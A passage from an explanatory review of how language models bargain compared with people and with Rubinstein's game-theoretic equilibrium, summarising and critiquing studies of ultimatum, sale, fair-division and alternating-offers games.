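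The sale game produced a clearer mistake. When the buyer valued the item at about ten times the seller's cost, GPT-4 countered the seller's opening price with a higher one in 41% of games, compared with 11% under normal values. A self-interested buyer would have no reason to do this. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 believed it had to meet the seller in the middle. Its counteroffers were generally close to the average of the last two proposals, whereas a player in Rubinstein's equilibrium would not concede gradually.

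In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) repeated the NegotiationArena games with newer models. In the ultimatum game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged $83.35 as Player 1 against GPT-4.1 mini. Ríos and colleagues present this as evidence that stronger models exploit weaker ones. That average is also much closer to equilibrium than the 2024 results, because the equilibrium split in this game is extremely unequal.

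They also found that the final price in the sale game closely followed the seller's first offer, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both teams call this anchoring, a bias that gives the first number too much influence. The correlation alone is weak evidence of a mistake, since players who always agree on the first offer, as Rubinstein predicts, would produce a perfect correlation. The sellers' opening prices are better evidence, because they clustered around 50 and other multiples of five even when the seller's costs were quite different.

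### Backward induction on small game trees

In *Game-theoretic LLM*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the reasoning needed to solve bargaining games with a known last round, though they did not use Rubinstein's game. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and o1 five games in which players take turns and know all the payoffs. They then added a workflow, a fixed series of prompts that leads the model through backward induction before it acts.

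The most demanding of these was Trigame. Alice chooses 1 or 2, then Bob does, then Alice does again. The workflow starts with Alice's last move and keeps only her better option in each case:

| Alice's first move | Bob's move | Alice's best last move | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Alice would like to get 20, but if she opens with 1, Bob will choose 2, because he prefers 4 to 3. That leaves Alice with 3. If she opens with 2, Bob will choose 1 and she will get 4. Alice should therefore open with 2.

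GPT-4o never reached this outcome in ten trials without the workflow, but did so nine times with it. Sonnet improved from zero to six and Opus from one to seven. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, succeeded every time with or without the workflow. Letting the players talk first raised GPT-4o's score to five out of ten without the workflow.

The workflow helped less in another game, where the correct first move ends the game with nothing for either side. Even with the workflow, GPT-4o succeeded in only two of ten trials. In one example, Opus chose to continue because it had "a chance at a positive reward of 1", but it could get that reward only if the other player, Bob, acted against his own interests. The same error would lead to a bad opening offer in Rubinstein's game, because a good offer depends on predicting what the other player will do after refusing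 it.

These games have at most three moves, with two options at each. As with STRIDE's tools, GPT-4o's success shows only that it could follow the steps when prompted, not that it could solve a bargaining game with many rounds and a continuous range of offers.

### Fair division instead of equilibrium

Hua and colleagues built a second workflow for "Deal or No Deal", in which two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player's values for the full set add up to 10, and neither knows the other's values. The researchers chose difficult cases, in which the players wanted similar items, and reported results for 44 of them.

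The workflow is designed to reach an envy-free deal, in which neither player would prefer the other's items. The agent begins by treating all possible values for its opponent as equally likely. It proposes the division that gives it the most points and still has some chance of being envy-free. If the opponent refuses, the agent updates its beliefs about the opponent's values and tries again.

| Player on both sides | Agreement, no workflow | Total points, no workflow | Agreement, workflow | Total points, workflow |
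|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 11.11 | 100% | 12.11 |
| o1 | 75.0% | 8.82 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 7.14 | 100% | 12.18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47.7% | 5.70 | 100% | 12.31 |
| Humans | 68.2% | 6.64 | – | – |

The best envy-free deals would have averaged 12.48 points, so the workflow brought all three models close to the maximum. Closeness to that maximum does not measure equilibrium play, because the total here depends on giving each item to the player who values it more, whereas in Rubinstein's game every division has the same total value if the players agree at once. Hua and colleagues chose fairness over equilibrium. They say equilibrium play would leave the responder with as little as possible and rarely occurs in practice.

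Hua et al.'s results contradict their claim that all the models did better than the human baseline. Without the workflow, Opus did worse than people on both agreement and total points. GPT-4o earned more points than people but reached fewer agreements, and fewer of its deals were envy-free.

When only one player used the workflow, its emphasis on fairness left that player with lower earnings than the opponent in all six pairings. With GPT-4o on both sides, for example, Alice earned 3.66 with the workflow and Bob earned 6.18 without it. Using the workflow could still be worthwhile, since Alice earned only 2.80 when neither player used it.

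Hua and colleagues conclude that Sonnet faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would reject the workflow even though both would do better if they used it. This conclusion depends on an apparent typing error. In their analysis, Bob earns 5.07 when only he uses the workflow, but in their experimental results he earns 5.70. Bob earns 5.57 when neither player uses it, so the correct figure would give him a slight reason to adopt it. The difference is too small to be reliable with 44 cases, but the correction removes the basis for the claimed dilemma.

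Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues studied a similar choice between bargaining agents in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, using nine language model versions and several simpler strategies. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance of total gains and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid, tough strategy exposed consistent weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models.

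## How the models compare with human bargainers

People don't follow the equilibrium either. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) summarizes decades of results from the ultimatum game, where a self-interested proposer should offer almost nothing. Human proposers offer about 40% on average, and responders often reject offers below 20%. People give less in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, so proposers in the ultimatum game seem to offer more partly to avoid rejection.

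The size of the sum also affects how people bargain, although in theory it should not. In 2011, Andersen and colleagues published an experiment with 916 people in northeast India, where the largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected fewer low offers.

### People in alternating-offers games

In 1985, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested a two-round game in which 100 pence shrank to 25 after a rejection. The responder could get at most 25 pence by refusing, so the equilibrium opening offer was about 25. The most common offer was 50 pence. But when the second players opened a new game, their most common offer was close to 25, which suggested that people could learn the equilibrium with a little experience.

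Later experiments cast doubt on this. In 1988, Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel varied the number of rounds and found that the most common first offer equaled the sum that would remain in round two. That is the equilibrium offer in a two-round game but not in a longer one. Their participants seemed to look only one round ahead.

In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) tested whether people reason backward from the last round by recording which information they looked up on screen during a three-round bargaining game. The sum to be divided started at $5 and halved each round, so the equilibrium first offer was about $1.25. The average offer was $2.11, and the searches showed that people looked ahead only to a limited extent. People offered only slightly less to a robot, so concern for the other player explained little of the gap. When people who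 had learned backward induction bargained with people who had not, offers ended up halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11.

Limited lookahead doesn't fully explain how people bargain. In Ochs and Roth (1989), responders rejected a substantial share of first offers, and several then proposed deals that would have left them worse off than accepting. For example, a responder with a δ of 0.4 who refuses $30 and then asks for $60 would get the equivalent of only $24. Ochs and Roth found the same pattern in data from earlier experiments and suggested that players cared about something other than money.

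A model therefore usually cannot both imitate people well and play the equilibrium well. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for human participants needs it to make generous offers and to reject some offers even when doing so loses money. In a test of backward induction, the same behavior counts as a mistake. An agent that bargains with real people on someone's behalf should not automatically imitate people or play the equilibrium, because its best offer depends on what those people will accept.

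### Models in the ultimatum game

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models how they would divide sums from $10 to $10,000 and what share they would accept as responders. The models played for themselves in some prompts and advised a person in others. The opponent was either a person or another AI.

| Player | Average offer | Average minimum acceptable share |
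|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |
| People, in earlier experiments | 40–50% | Often reject less than 20% |

GPT-5 mini was closest to equilibrium in both roles, and its answers hardly changed with the amount at stake. The larger Llama model looks the most human on average, but that average is misleading because it combines very different offers. With $10 at stake, the model offered about 92% of the money when playing for itself against another AI and about 20% when advising a person.

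Playing near the equilibrium would work poorly against people. Araujo and Uhlig estimated how much of the highest possible payoff each model gave up, assuming that people reject offers below 25%. When playing for itself, GPT-5 mini gave up about 8% against an AI and about 60% against a person. Very generous models also lost a lot, because they offered more than the responder required.

Polachek and colleagues compared ten models with people more directly by using the wording and stakes of the Indian experiment. Four models offered more than people at every stake, two offered less, and the other four varied. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the sum grew. Half the models did not consistently offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, so they did not respond sensibly to the risk of rejection. Telling the models to act like a human generally raised their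 offers, even though many were already more generous than people.

### People and GPT-5.4 in the same game

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) ran an alternating-offers experiment with both human and AI opponents, so their results can be compared with a calculated equilibrium and with human play. They recruited 78 people at the University of Osaka, and each played ten games over 100 points. Player 1 made the offers in rounds one and three, and Player 2 in round two. The discount factor δ was 0.6 for Player 1 and 0.4 for Player 2, a combination Ochs and Roth had used.

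In round three, Player 1 would take all 100 points. Getting 100 points then is worth the same to Player 1 as getting 60 in round two, so Player 2 would offer 60 in round two and keep 40. Those 40 points are worth 16 to Player 2 in round one. In equilibrium, Player 1 opens by offering 16 and keeps 84.

One group of 26 people played against each other, and another group played against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A third group also played against GPT-5.4, but the AI's earnings could go to a person, because each participant had a 50% chance of receiving what an AI agent had earned against someone else.

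| | Human opponent | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, earnings may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits offered by people, out of 130 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Share of opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Games settled in round one | 88.5% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| Games with no agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

Most games ended in round one, as Rubinstein's model predicts, but the split was far from equilibrium. People offered slightly less to GPT-5.4 than to one another, and were about as willing to accept a low offer from it as from a person. Their opening offers fell by about one point with each game they played but stayed far above 16.

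When the AI's earnings could go to a person, people offered no more than before but accepted far more of its low offers. Fu and colleagues suggest this was because refusing would now hurt a person. People were also more willing to accept these offers than ones made by a person, perhaps because the person who would benefit was not to blame for the offer.

GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 games, which is close to what people offered one another. An offer of 40 also equals what Player 2 would get by taking everything in round two, so it fits the one-round lookahead seen in the 1988 experiment.

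When Fu and colleagues separately asked GPT-5.4 to explain its opening offers, it offered 40 about 75% of the time and the equilibrium offer of 16 only 10% of the time. In one explanation, it wrote that Player 2 could get at most 16 by refusing, because 100 points in round three would be worth only 16. This reasoning is wrong because Player 1 makes the last offer, so Player 2 has no reason to expect 100 points in round three. The result matches the equilibrium offer only because the discount factors in this experiment, 0.6 and 0.4, add up to 1.

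GPT-5.4 also rejected offers and then made counteroffers that were worth less to it, as Ochs and Roth had found people doing. The researchers gave it every opening offer from 0 to 100, 100 times each. It accepted 30% of the time at 24 points, 62% at 30 and 98% at 38. When it refused, it usually offered 60 and kept 40, which is the equilibrium counteroffer. But those 40 points are worth 16 in round one, so it would have done better to accept 24 or 30. In the games against people, 40 of its 41 rejections were of this kind, compared with 11 of 15 when people played each other.

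These acceptance rates also show why equilibrium play would have done badly. GPT-5.4 would almost always refuse the equilibrium opening offer of 16, and its usual counteroffer of 60 would be worth only 36 to Player 1. An opening offer of 38 would earn Player 1 about 61 on average, so the average human offer of 38.2 was close to the most profitable one.

### People against Gemini in GLEE

GLEE has much more human data, but the data are harder to interpret. Shapira and colleagues recruited 3,405 people online across all three types of game. The bargaining games covered 78 of the benchmark's configurations. Every person played against Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is also the reference point for the scores.

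As first proposers, people earned 6.6 points more than the reference, while the best models earned only 1.4 points more. As second players, people earned 17.1 points less than the reference, while no model was more than 1.5 points below it. The only model people faced was Gemini 1.5 Flash, so these gaps may partly reflect how people and that model happened to play against each other. The stakes were also low, as a sample instruction screen listed an average bonus of 15 cents.

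Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to anchoring on the first offer. The correlation between the first offer and the opener's final payoff was 0.63 when a model opened and a person responded, but 0.18 when a person opened and a model responded. They conclude that models judge offers more rationally than people do.

As with the sale prices in NegotiationArena, the correlations alone are weak evidence of anchoring, because they also depend on which offers the responder accepts. Suppose that in four games the opener asks for 55%, 65%, 75% and 85%. If the responder accepts every time, the correlation between the opener's demand and payoff is exactly 1. If the responder instead refuses the two highest demands and they agree on an even split one round later, with δ at 0.9, the opener's payoffs are 55, 65, 45 and 45, and the correlation is about −0.67. The correlations differ because the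 second responder is harder to please, and neither responder needs to be anchored to produce them.

The comparison changes both who opens and who responds, and people may open with a different range of demands than Gemini does. A better test would randomly assign the opening demand and measure its effect on the counteroffer after a rejection. Anchoring may still be part of the explanation.

### How people and models concede

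*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how humans negotiated the sale of a house with how four small OpenAI models did, using 100 self-play negotiations per model. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, but neither knew the other's limit. The game did not specify any discounting, so it tests how closely the models resemble human bargainers rather than how close they come to Rubinstein's split.

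The median human deal was $230,000, which split the surplus evenly. The median for both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini was $225,000, a price that gave the buyer the entire surplus. The median was about $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1 nano. The results barely changed when the players could exchange only numbers.

To describe how each side conceded, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to its offers:

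offer in round x = d + b·tanh(ax − c)

Here *a* sets how quickly the offers move, *b* is half the total distance they move, *c* sets when they move fastest, and *d* is the midpoint. They used *a* to calculate a rigidity index, 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of rounds. A score near 1 means a player made nearly all its concessions in a short burst, and a score near 0 means it conceded steadily.

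Human buyers scored 0.64 and human sellers 0.72. The models scored similarly as sellers, at 0.56 to 0.74, but only 0.01 to 0.39 as buyers. These scores are weaker evidence than the prices because the negotiations lasted only five or six turns on average, and with so few turns, a curve with four adjustable parameters can fit very different patterns almost equally well.

The models also responded poorly to bargaining power. Shah and colleagues varied each side's time pressure and its alternatives to a deal. With full details about the house, o4-mini's median price was $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when the seller was weak, the opposite of what theory predicts. GPT-4o mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios. Without human results for these scenarios, we can't tell whether people would have done better.

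People and models may bargain differently even when they earn similar amounts. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade colored chips that each player valued differently. In the medium-difficulty version, language models achieved 62% of the greatest possible gains and people 59%. But GPT-4o made cautious offers that gave a lot to the other models, which usually accepted. People proposed trades that looked fairer, and other people rejected them more often.

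### Predicting what people will accept

A model's own offers don't show how well it can predict what human bargainers will do. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well models predict decisions that people had made in GLEE and other games, including 1,788 decisions to accept or reject a bargaining offer. They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with aligned versions of the same models, trained further to give responses that people approve of.

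For each decision, the researchers gave the model the game's rules and history, then measured the probability it assigned to "accept" and "reject". They scored each model by how well these probabilities correlated with what people did. In bargaining, the base model had the higher correlation in 75 of 79 usable pairs. Across all the games, base models still scored higher about five times as often as their counterparts when both versions received identical prompts, so differences in prompt format did not explain the result.

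Aligned models won 61 to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from round two onward. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart argue that alignment teaches models how people are supposed to behave, which works until players start reacting to each other. After a rejection, people may retaliate or hold out in ways that human raters would not endorse.

"Supposed to" can mean fair or strategically rational, and in bargaining these usually differ. The evidence that alignment favors equilibrium comes from separate one-shot games, in which each player chooses between two actions. In those games, the aligned models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models. Human choices correlated with it at 0.62, so predicting the equilibrium also helped to predict people.

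The researchers did not make the same comparison with Rubinstein's equilibrium. Their bargaining results show that alignment makes models worse at predicting people after the first round, but not that it moves the models' predictions closer to that equilibrium. A model also may not play the way it expects people to play.
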